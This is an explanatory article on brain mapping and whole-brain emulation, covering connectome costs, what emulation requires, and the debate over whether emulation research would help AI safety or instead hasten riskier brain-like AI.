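# Brain mapping, whole-brain emulation and the worry that neuroscience speeds up AI more than AI safety

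## What brain mapping and whole-brain emulation are

Connectomics is the science and technology of mapping a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Some people who make these maps, called connectomes, hope that a computer will one day run a copy of a human brain, which is known as whole-brain emulation. Some AI safety researchers fear that the knowledge gained along the way will help people build more powerful AI before it helps anyone make AI safe, while others expect brain maps to do more for safety.

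Brain mappers themselves have promoted their work as a way to advance both AI and AI safety. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) set out the plans of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops cheaper mapping methods. Payne listed "powerful brain-inspired AI systems" and "enhanced AI safety based on the human brain" as a single benefit of mapping a mouse brain. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a different hope, that emulations could multiply the amount of trusted human thinking available as superhuman AI arrives.

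### How researchers make a connectome

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It receives input along branching fibres, and when it gets enough input it fires, sending a brief pulse (a spike) down a longer fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters. These make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron can have thousands of synapses, so most of the work in mapping even a small brain is following fine, tangled branches.

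Light microscopes cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and many of the relevant structures measure about 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Connectomics has therefore relied on electron microscopes, which resolve far finer detail but only one thin layer at a time. Researchers slice dead tissue, image the layers, trace the neurons with software and check the result by hand.

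The map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Cell* in September 2026, shows how much labour brain mapping takes. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from the British public research funder UKRI. A microscope scanned the surface of each piece, a machine shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair, and the microscope scanned again. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, that seven microscopes did this for 13 months. The stacked images contain 160 trillion three-dimensional pixels, each 8 nanometres on a side, and cover 0.082 cubic millimetres.

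Software then aligned the images and traced each neuron through the stack. Other programs marked the synapses, with 46 million sending sites facing 312 million receiving sites. About 82% of the marks were correct, and the programs found about 81% of the actual synapses.

Tracing software tends to break one neuron into fragments or fuse two into one. People fix these errors by scrolling through the images. For the male fly, this took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and branch more, and Schons puts the time at 40 hours or more per neuron. At that pace, proofreading the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

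Even a "complete" connectome is missing connections. In the male fly map, only 40% of the detected connections join two proofread neurons, because more than half of the receiving sites are on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. That is probably why UKRI counts 124 million connections, while the software detected 312 million receiving sites. The loss matters less than these figures suggest, because the map has about five synapses for each of its 25.6 million links between pairs of neurons, so a link often remains when one synapse is missing. Berg and colleagues found that earlier fly maps were no more complete.

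Several groups are trying to make tracing cheaper. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as twenty times its original size, so that an ordinary light microscope can image its synapses. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes do not show. E11 Bio adds barcodes to this method by making each neuron produce its own random combination of protein tags, so that software can match two fragments of the same cell across a gap. Eighteen tags give 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, and Payne expects to need millions or billions of combinations. Google Research has worked on tracing software, and Schons credits its tool PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold.

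### What exists and what a mouse would cost

The fullest survey of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Most of the figures below for the worm, mouse and human come from it and from Schons's essay. The fly count comes from *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), a statement by the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, one of the groups that led the work.

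| Nervous system | Neurons | Map so far | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete: first in 1986, about ten by now | Simultaneous activity of more than about half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 (male, brain and nerve cord) | Complete: female brain in 2024, male brain and nerve cord in September 2026 | Whole-brain activity, most molecular detail |
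| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | Traced by software, 2025 | Proofreading of most neurons |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | None | The map: $100 million to low hundreds of millions if software takes over proofreading, tens of billions with recent methods |
| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 2024 (0.00007% of the brain) | Nearly everything: perhaps $100 billion for a first map |

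Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, a post by two of the project's scientists, describes the male fly map as the largest brain map to date. It is the largest map of a whole brain and has the most neurons, but the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has more synapses, about 523 million by automatic count, and covers twelve times the volume. Unlike the fly maps, the mouse map is also paired with recordings of brain activity. Researchers made these while the mouse watched short video clips, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue (Princeton University, 2025). According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, the work took more than seven years and involved more than 150 scientists. The map of the human sample is much rougher. People had fully proofread only 104 of its some 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

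The usual starting point for estimating the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain is a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons quotes it as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for people to proofread the software's work. The project would take up to 17 years. Payne, adapting the same estimate, adds $800 million for aligning and tracing the images, and says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total. By those figures, its share is about 86% at the low end of the range and reaches 95% only at the high end.

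Later experience suggests the estimate was, if anything, low. E11 Bio (2025) pointed out that tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons thoroughly had taken over a million manual fixes, which implies a cost of tens of billions of dollars for the whole brain. Schons's figure of about $1,000 to proofread one rodent neuron gives a similar total of $70 billion for 70 million neurons.

Current estimates are far lower because they assume that most of this labour disappears. Schons writes of a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay puts the first map in the low hundreds of millions and each further one in the tens of millions. In December 2024, Payne aimed to cut costs a hundredfold within five years and thought later maps might cost as little as $10 million. PATHFINDER might cut the cost per neuron 80-fold, from $1,000 to $12.50, but the whole mouse brain would still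 cost nearly $900 million. Reaching $100 million would therefore take much more than one better tracing tool, and the figure is best read as a forecast about automation that has not yet happened at this scale. Storage is a smaller problem, but Payne notes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the software will have to compress them as they arrive.

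The largest public programme, run by the US National Institutes of Health, has more modest goals. It plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. Some leading mapmakers don't want to take on bigger projects. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly map, now wants to offer smaller comparative projects to biologists who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

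### What emulation needs besides wiring

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, including over long periods. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

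The survey and the essay divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from the two. Mapping is the most advanced of the three. A connectome, or wiring map, shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how each one behaves, including how much input makes it fire, how fast it recovers, and how strongly it acts on its neighbours. Modellers need recordings from living animals to set those values.

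*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a revised summary from January 2026, says that no experiment has recorded a whole brain, in any animal, at the level of single neurons and single spikes. Electrodes detect individual spikes but usually sample only about a thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, covers up to a million cells in a mouse but is too slow to separate the spikes. The best recordings in the worm capture about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls, because no current algorithm can follow the twisting of its body. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole mammalian brain in this detail will remain extremely hard, for physical reasons, even as mammalian wiring maps become feasible. If so, anyone emulating a mouse would have to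 infer much of what its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

An electron microscope image shows the outlines of cells in grey, but it shows little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which channels let current through a neuron's membrane. Those molecules help determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the neuron fires. Most existing models also leave out hormones and other modulating chemicals, which change how whole circuits behave.

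A connectome also shows the brain at only one moment. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, and a program with fixed synapses could not form lasting memories the way the original brain did. An emulation therefore needs the rules for these changes, which make up the brain's learning algorithm, as distinct from what the brain has already learned. The emulation also needs a body, or a simulated body in a simulated world, because a brain's activity depends on a steady flow of sensation and on the results of its own movements.

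Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20 of the processors now used for AI, and a human brain about 20,000, though in both cases the processors would spend much of their time moving data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and they gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run demonstrated what the hardware could do, but it is little evidence of how near a human emulation is. Simulations based on real fly brain maps are much smaller and better grounded,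 but reproduce only a few behaviours.

Modellers mostly lack wiring and activity data from the same animal. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same fish's brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal of this size, under a million neurons, could come in three to eight years. For larger brains, the essay's guess is about $1 billion for a first mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s, though the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. (The human figure is less than the $100 billion for a human map alone, presumably because the map figure assumes today's equipment prices.) The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades off. Schons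 expects the first emulations to be generic, built from the data of many individuals. A generic model would not copy a particular person, which matters to anyone who hopes to emulate people they already trust.

### Today's AI and the terms of the dispute

Developers built today's strongest AI systems without copying a brain or needing a connectome. These systems are large neural networks, programs with around a trillion or more adjustable numbers, which developers tune by training the programs on huge amounts of text and other data. The name comes from the brain, and neuroscience has given AI some ideas. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the survey, calls modern AI designs "fundamentally different from brains", and Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers.

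In AI research, capabilities are what AI systems can do, and alignment is the work of making their aims and conduct match what people intend or value. A system can improve in one without improving in the other, and a more capable system with the wrong aims can do more harm.

Neuromorphic AI is AI built on principles taken from brains without copying any particular brain. Some authors call it "brain-like AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for a kind of computer chip, which is a different subject. The worry about connectomics is largely that it could lead to neuromorphic AI. Someone who learned from a brain map how the cortex learns might be able to build a machine that learns the same way long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, and that machine would lack the human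 character that makes emulation attractive to some safety researchers.

Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and it is judged by which arrive first. For example, a safety method might be due in 2040 and the dangerous capability it guards against in 2042. If a neuroscience discovery brings the method forward by two years and the capability by five, the capability will arrive in 2037, a year before the method, even though the discovery helped safety research.

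## What a working human emulation would do for AI safety

A human emulation is attractive for AI safety because it would come with human values. Developers of other AI have to instil good aims and then check that the training worked, whereas a faithful copy of a decent person would have that person's aims from the start. The LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes the danger to the partial results that come before an emulation, but says a finished one might give humanity "a solid shot at ending the acute risk of unaligned AGI".

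The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is much more sceptical. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists it under the LessWrong username djbinder. It considers when an emulation could exist relative to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and whether having one would matter. It covers only the period in which AGI and then superintelligence arrive, not later uses or the moral status of emulations. Its figures are rough, and Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them.

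djbinder expects a human emulation to come at least about a year after AGI, and sees only two advantages over other AI worth examining: the emulation would keep a particular person's identity and expertise, and it would have human values. Predictable thinking is easier to design into a new system than to get by copying a brain. If the public wants humans overseeing AI, living people with AI tools can do that more cheaply.

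### Fast copies of trusted people

The most common proposal is to scan a few people who are good at alignment research and run many copies of them at high speed. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about one such plan, with the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. Its organiser compares the plan to OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment researcher, but says people might have better reason to trust a copied human than a language model. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests using copies for the more modest job of checking AI systems. If copies were much cheaper to consult than living people, developers could use human judgement at many more points when building and running a system.

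All of this assumes that the copies would be cheap, fast and reliable, and djbinder doubts all three.

The cost comes mainly from memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and keeping track of their states takes roughly 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100, a widely used AI processor, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 of them. The memo's central figure is 20,000, which assumes that modellers can discard many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has yet shown that this is safe in a detailed brain model. At $2 per processor per hour, 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour.

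The emulation's speed is also limited, because the program has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the processors must finish one step before any of them starts the next. With 20,000 processors, the update takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the processors to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update. An hour of the emulation's thinking would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional's. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

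The comparison with wages is a little unfair, because no employer can hire a second copy of the best researcher in a field. But running a hundred copies all year would cost about $35 billion for at most 500 years of thinking. It would also take two million processors, about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 according to the forecast djbinder uses. A government might pay that in an emergency, but nobody would pay it for routine checking, so the cost is a stronger objection to the more modest proposal than to the ambitious one.

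Reliability worries me-too sceptics and enthusiasts alike, because small chemical differences can change a person.

Antidepressants alter how people respond to emotion, sedatives impair memory, and a single gene variant measurably changes how people think. If an emulation's rules for changing its synapses were slightly wrong, it might be recognisably the same person but with different moods and drives. djbinder thinks scanning someone could well produce a copy who is "effectively drunk or insane". The scan also destroys the brain, so a failed copy would mean the death of anyone who was scanned alive.

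The philosopher Mandelbaum, who wrote *Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of emulation, has raised the possibility that an emulated brain would have no drives. A former student set out the argument in a comment on the blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. It starts from evidence that people consciously experience more than they can take in and report. If they do, the argument goes, experience must depend on something besides the brain's wiring. It also holds that being drawn to some things and avoiding others requires experience, so a copy of the wiring alone would have no motives.

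Each step is open to dispute, especially the last, since a program can seek some outcomes and avoid others whether or not it feels anything. Serious plans also copy more than the wiring. The worry about chemistry is stronger. In the dialogue, davidad gave about a 70% chance that proteins in neurons' membranes would block the plan, because microscopists may be unable to label enough kinds of these proteins.

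### Copies that last seconds, hours or weeks

An emulation might be accurate at first and then drift away from the person, so it matters how long the accuracy lasts. The usual argument for leaving slow chemistry out of a brain model, which davidad lays out, is that people react too quickly for chemicals to travel far, so fast thinking must depend on voltages across membranes and signals crossing synapses. That is a good reason to expect a model without slow chemistry to be accurate over seconds, but over days the chemistry matters because it changes the synapses. djbinder estimates that a copy with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

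In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a reader predicted that near-term research would produce "t-humans", snapshots that behave like a person for a time t. These short-lived copies could still work together. One copy would pass parts of a question to fresh copies and judge their answers, and those copies could do the same. AI researchers call this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The essayist and the commenter then debated how long each copy would have to last for such a group to "save the world" within five years.

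| How long the copy stays accurate | The commenter | The essayist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | Too short to trust its judgement | About as useful as a current AI model |
| 2 to 30 minutes | — | Probably not enough |
| 5 to 10 hours | — | Might be enough, but perhaps 100 to 10,000 times less efficient than using people |
| 2 weeks | Possibly much better than nearly all current AI at making decisions the person would stand by | — |
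| 1 month | — | Probably enough |
| 6 months | More than a 20% chance of being enough | Plausible, but about as hard to build as a copy that lasts indefinitely |

The commenter argued that if Alice's copy hands work to copies of Bob and Claire, her verdict on the results deserves more trust than an AI model's. The essayist replied that a person with 30 seconds cannot tell good work from bad, and so must either let serious mistakes through or reject almost everything. Explaining a hard problem to a short-lived copy also uses up much of its time. Operators could save a copy after it had spent eight hours reading and restart it from that point each time, but someone would still have to understand the whole problem well enough to divide it up.

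They also disagreed about what would go wrong. The commenter suggested that random noise in each neuron might average out, while subtly false memories could do far more harm. The essayist expects whole processes to be missing, so a copy would fail to form new concepts or to dread things it should. Missing processes seem more likely, given how little anyone knows about the slower changes in neurons.

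These durations are guesses, but the essayist proposed a way to improve them. Researchers who took six months to discover something could say whether colleagues, given the best possible briefing at the halfway point, would have finished within four and a half months. Their answers would show how much of a discovery one person can pass to another in writing. Both sides already agree that a copy lasting 30 seconds wouldn't be worth building, and the minimum will probably rise as AI models keep improving.

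### Doing the work of other AI

Emulations might also make it easier to restrict other AI. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that if emulations did much of the work that companies want from AI, there would be less reason to develop other AI. A government could then slow or ban it at a lower economic cost. Emulations would also fear being enslaved on a private server, and their demands for protection could lead to closer policing of large computers, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

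For this to work, emulations would have to compete with other AI on price and quality, which djbinder expects they never will. Evolution shaped the brain under tight physical limits, and much of the brain does things that office work does not need and a purpose-built system can leave out. The post itself concedes that copied people would need breaks and that ethics would restrict how employers used them. It adds that their work could speed up economic growth so much that AI development would get more money even if its share of the economy shrank.

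A ban on AGI research would therefore have to come first, and stay in force while emulations were still expensive. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay proposed banning AGI research and then funding emulation. The essayist objected that emulation research would yield the kind of knowledge the ban was meant to suppress.

An economy that ran on copied people would also create the most opportunities to mistreat them. Whoever controlled the computers could duplicate, pause or delete a worker. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them dangerously unaligned. For example, staged tests, alterations and shutdowns are ordinary safety measures for software, but using them on a copied person without consent would wrong that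 person.

Some people think the risk of suffering outweighs every benefit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post would slow emulation research because sadists could create many minds in extreme pain. *The problem of artificial suffering* recounts the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a global moratorium on work that might produce conscious machines, to prevent an "explosion of negative phenomenology", or a vast increase in conscious suffering. The forum post's writer replied that the choice was about when digital minds arrive, and that fear of such abuse would bring stricter control of computers, though this is a hopeful prediction about politics. Emulating a few dozen legally protected volunteers for research would pose a much smaller risk than creating an emulated workforce of millions, which is a reason to prefer the research use.

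### A starting point for superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to make an emulation superintelligent, step by step, while preserving its concern for people. The essayist has a similar plan, in which the copied person would improve their own mind and then find a way to stop dangerous AI. Such a plan works only if the copy is fully human at the start and keeps its values through every change.

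The first condition could fail before anyone tries to enhance the copy. Modellers who lack data about some part of the brain may train a substitute that performs well without working the same way. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a copy that matches a human over 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its learning rules do the same job as the human ones but in a different way. The essayist also thinks many features of the brain are necessary for humane values, and that a copy without one of them might be unsafe to run at all.

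A drug can change someone's personality, so an alteration large enough to make an emulated person far cleverer could change much more. djbinder suspects that the effects would be harder to interpret in a copied brain than in an artificial system whose design engineers control. A crude method, such as altering copies at random and keeping the cleverest, would do nothing to preserve their values and would produce many damaged minds. Testing would also get harder with each step, because the testers would be judging someone further above their own intelligence.

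Even a copy that kept its values might misuse its position. The essayist grants that power could corrupt an enhanced emulation, and that it would be cut off from the rest of humanity. One commenter considers this a major danger in its own right, because societies with very unequal power have rarely treated their weaker members well. Several emulations of different people could watch one another, but that would multiply the cost, and whoever owned the computers would still hold great power over them.

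The essayist thinks the gamble would be worth taking, with safeguards, because other AI will most likely wipe out humanity. The conclusion depends heavily on that premise, since someone who puts the risk from other AI at a few per cent has much less reason to give one person's copy that much power. The plan also depends on other developers holding back while the emulation catches up, which djbinder thinks is unlikely without a global moratorium.

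### A source of data on human values

Researchers could instead study an emulation to learn what people value, and use the results to align other AI. This would take fewer copies, and they wouldn't have to be superhuman. It would also permit experiments that are impossible with living people. *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, which traces most of its ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, points out that saved copies would make experiments on education, motivation and productivity much cheaper and less noisy. To study values, an experimenter could run the same saved copy twice from exactly the same state of mind, word a moral question differently each time, and see whether the answer changed.

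djbinder doubts the proposal's assumption that a working emulation would reveal something important that researchers could not learn more easily. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. Because people differ, one emulation might be a poor guide to everyone else. Neuroscientists would probably learn anything useful about the brain's reward circuits long before a complete emulation existed.

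Some advocates hope to use an emulation to learn what people would come to value after years of careful reflection, which interviews cannot show. But the emulation would have to stay accurate for years, and nobody could check its conclusions against those of the original person. The experiments also raise the problem of consent again, since each restarted copy may be someone with interests of their own. Even with a better description of human values, developers would still have to make an AI system act on them, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

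### The estimate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars

djbinder also tried to estimate what spending on emulation before AGI would achieve. The result was a reduction in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 0.3 of one is 0.003 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that emulations would matter only if governments recognised the danger of more advanced AI and agreed on a global moratorium, because better AI systems would otherwise outclass emulations too soon. It then works out in four steps the effect of spending $100 million.

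1. **Time saved.** If AGI is five years away, djbinder expects the field to spend about $250 million by then without the extra money. All the work together would bring emulation forward by one month, because AGI could quickly redo most of it. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the new total, so it gets credit for 0.3 months.
2. **The chance that the saved time matters.** Suppose that building an emulation takes T = 12 months and that the moratorium has the same chance, h, of collapsing in each month. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed in those Δ months. The probability of that is about hΔe^(−hT), which is highest when h = 1/T. It then equals Δ/(eT), or 0.3/(2.718 × 12), about 0.9%. Since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, djbinder lowers this to 0.3%.
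3. **The chance of being in such a world.** djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, and a 10% chance that politics then permits a moratorium. Multiplied together, these make 1%.
4. **The stakes.** In that world, having emulations before the moratorium collapses would cut existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points.

The product is 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The rate falls as spending rises, because ten times the money does not save ten times as many months. The memo gives 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment and 0.05 for a $1 billion one. djbinder thinks the smallest of these investments might be worthwhile.

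The answer depends heavily on the guesses. Raising both 10% figures to 50% would make it 25 times larger, at 7.5 basis points per billion. If the field's work saved six months instead of one, the answer would rise about sixfold again. The calculation also leaves out worlds where emulation arrives before AGI and subtracts nothing for the chance that the research speeds up other AI.

djbinder's fourth step, which the memo calls generous, gives a working emulation a very large value if it arrives in time. The total is low because djbinder sees only a small chance that the world would stop and wait for an emulation, and believes that money spent now would hardly speed up its arrival. The low total therefore does not show that a working emulation would be worth little.

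## Whether brain-like AI would arrive before emulation

Supporters of emulation have worried since at least 2011 that the research could produce something dangerous along the way, a possibility that djbinder's estimate leaves out. The original worry was that someone would use the results to build neuromorphic AI before anyone finished an emulation.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Most later discussion starts from the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what emulation would require. The organisers left out the social effects of emulation.

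The roadmap held that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, as someone can copy a key without knowing how the lock works. They would need to know how the small parts behave, such as how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and they would need a scan showing how the parts fit together. If both were accurate enough, a program that simulated the parts would think.

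If that is right, emulation could advance a long way without anyone learning what makes brains intelligent, and AI developers would have little to borrow. But Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in the roadmap that modellers would still need some understanding of the brain's higher functions to tell whether an emulation was working. They also listed AI among the fields that could gain practical applications from the work.

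### The 2011 workshop

Early on, people who thought about AI risk generally favoured emulation. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gave three reasons why emulation could help make later AI safe. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, which would help in choosing whom to copy and in designing institutions for the copies. Fast copies could monitor later, less human AI. They would also provide a great deal of research time per unit of computing power, so the designers of that later AI could rely more on theory and less on brute force. Salamon added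 that emulation would not be a stable end point and that more powerful AI would still follow.

In 2011, two years after the poll, a smaller group spent two days on the question following the Singularity Summit. Its best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The group thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation, but its deciding reason was that a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it.

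The participants reached this view despite having little confidence in the alternative. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first. The workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop had collected these opinions, so the number is best read as a measure of how pessimistic a small group was in 2011. The Singularity Institute, which published the report, accepted that the timing argument also counts against speeding up any other kind of AI.

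It isn't obvious that neuromorphic AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation. Knowing how a neuron behaves does not tell anyone how to build a mind, just as knowing how a transistor behaves is not enough to write a chess program. The usual answer is that evolution has already arranged neurons into an intelligent brain, and researchers can study and simulate its simpler parts before they can handle the whole.

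### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the worry into a general argument about "technology coupling", a term Bostrom credits to Shulman. Two technologies are coupled when developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, because the second is either a necessary step towards the first or an obvious thing to do next. Anyone practising differential technology development has to allow for coupling, because there is no point in speeding up a good technology if a much worse one must come first.

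The argument about emulation can be set out in six steps.

1. Three kinds of machine intelligence might arrive first: emulation, neuromorphic AI, or AI designed from scratch. Suppose that emulation would be the safest of them.
2. Work on emulation would yield a mass of anatomical data and much better models of cortical networks before anyone could run a whole brain.
3. With those results, engineers would have a good chance of building neuromorphic AI before anyone finished an emulation.
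4. Neuromorphic AI would probably be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch.
5. Without the push for emulation, AI designed from scratch might have come first.
6. The push could therefore replace the second-best outcome with the worst one, even if everyone behind it wanted the best.

Bostrom called the strength of the coupling in step 3 debatable for the reason already given in the roadmap, that an emulation does not require a theory of cognition. On the other side, AI researchers had borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour before, and the brain might still answer questions they cared about, such as whether the cortex has a standard processing unit and how such units learn. The short explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues for step 3 more simply, saying that modelling the brain's components will probably make AGI easier to design before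 anyone has worked out every detail of an exact copy.

Bostrom gave two main reasons for step 4. First, people who design a system from scratch usually have to know how it works, but people who assemble pieces copied from biology may get a working machine without knowing why it works. This is also true of emulations. Second, neuromorphic AI, unlike an emulation, would not have human motives by default. It would therefore be as hard to understand as an emulation and have aims as alien as those of other AI. Bostrom granted that some designs made from scratch would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones, so his ranking is about averages.

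Bostrom counts a program as an emulation, rather than neuromorphic AI, if it reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or of a generic human being. A program with a nearly perfect copy of the cortex but no working equivalent of human concern for others would be neuromorphic AI.

Even if a push for emulation succeeded, the world would go through two risky transitions, because AI designed from scratch can eventually outperform emulations. If p₁ is the chance of disaster when emulations arrive and p₂ is the chance of disaster when the later AI arrives, given that the world survived the first transition, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. If going straight to AI designed from scratch carries a 40% risk and the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk, developing emulations first lowers the total risk only if it cuts the later risk from 40% to below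 a third.

Bostrom thought emulation might reduce the risk from AI, since emulations could do much of the safety research. A project with a six-month lead, running emulations at 100,000 times human speed, would gain 50,000 years of thinking. djbinder's later calculation allows at most about five times human speed on current processors, so the same lead would give each copy two and a half years.

Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about controlling other AI, is not too worried about neuromorphic AI or the second transition, expects emulation and other AI to arrive at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. In a note in the book, he suggests that those who promote it anyway support scanning rather than computer models of neural circuits, because scanning probably helps AI developers less.

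### How good the odds would have to be

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if emulation comes first (counting both transitions), 50% if neuromorphic AI does, and 40% if AI designed from scratch does. Suppose also that AI designed from scratch is certain to come first without a push, and that either emulation or neuromorphic AI will come first with one.

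If the push has a 15% chance of yielding emulation first, the total risk is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 50% = 45.5%. That is higher than the 40% risk without a push, even though emulation is by far the safest of the three. If the chance of getting emulation first is q, the risk with a push is 50% − 30% × q, which is below 40% only when q is more than one in three.

The break-even chance is (N − A)/(N − E), where E, N and A are the risks from emulation, neuromorphic AI and AI designed from scratch. It changes a lot when the guesses for these risks change.

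| Emulation first | Neuromorphic AI first | AI designed from scratch first | Break-even chance of getting emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% | 40% | 9% |
| 35% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 83% |

The third row matters most for what follows. If neuromorphic AI is only slightly more dangerous than the AI people would have built otherwise, then pushing for emulation risks little and is justified even if its odds of success are poor. So the argument against pushing for emulation requires a substantial difference in safety between the two kinds of AI, as well as a likely spillover from emulation research into neuromorphic AI.

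### Eth's reply and the case for neural probes

Eth (2017) gave the fullest reply in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Eth accepted that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three but argued that pushing for emulation could still be worthwhile if its supporters chose the right technology to promote.

Eth pictured expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As designs become more like a human brain, safety at first falls, because the systems get messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises steeply as they approach a full copy, because the system starts to have human values of its own, and it ends higher than it began. The curve is an illustration, not based on data, and nobody knows how wide the dip is. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation, whereas Bostrom would count it as an emulation if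 it had the full range of human tendencies. This disagreement matters because Schons expects the first emulations to be generic.

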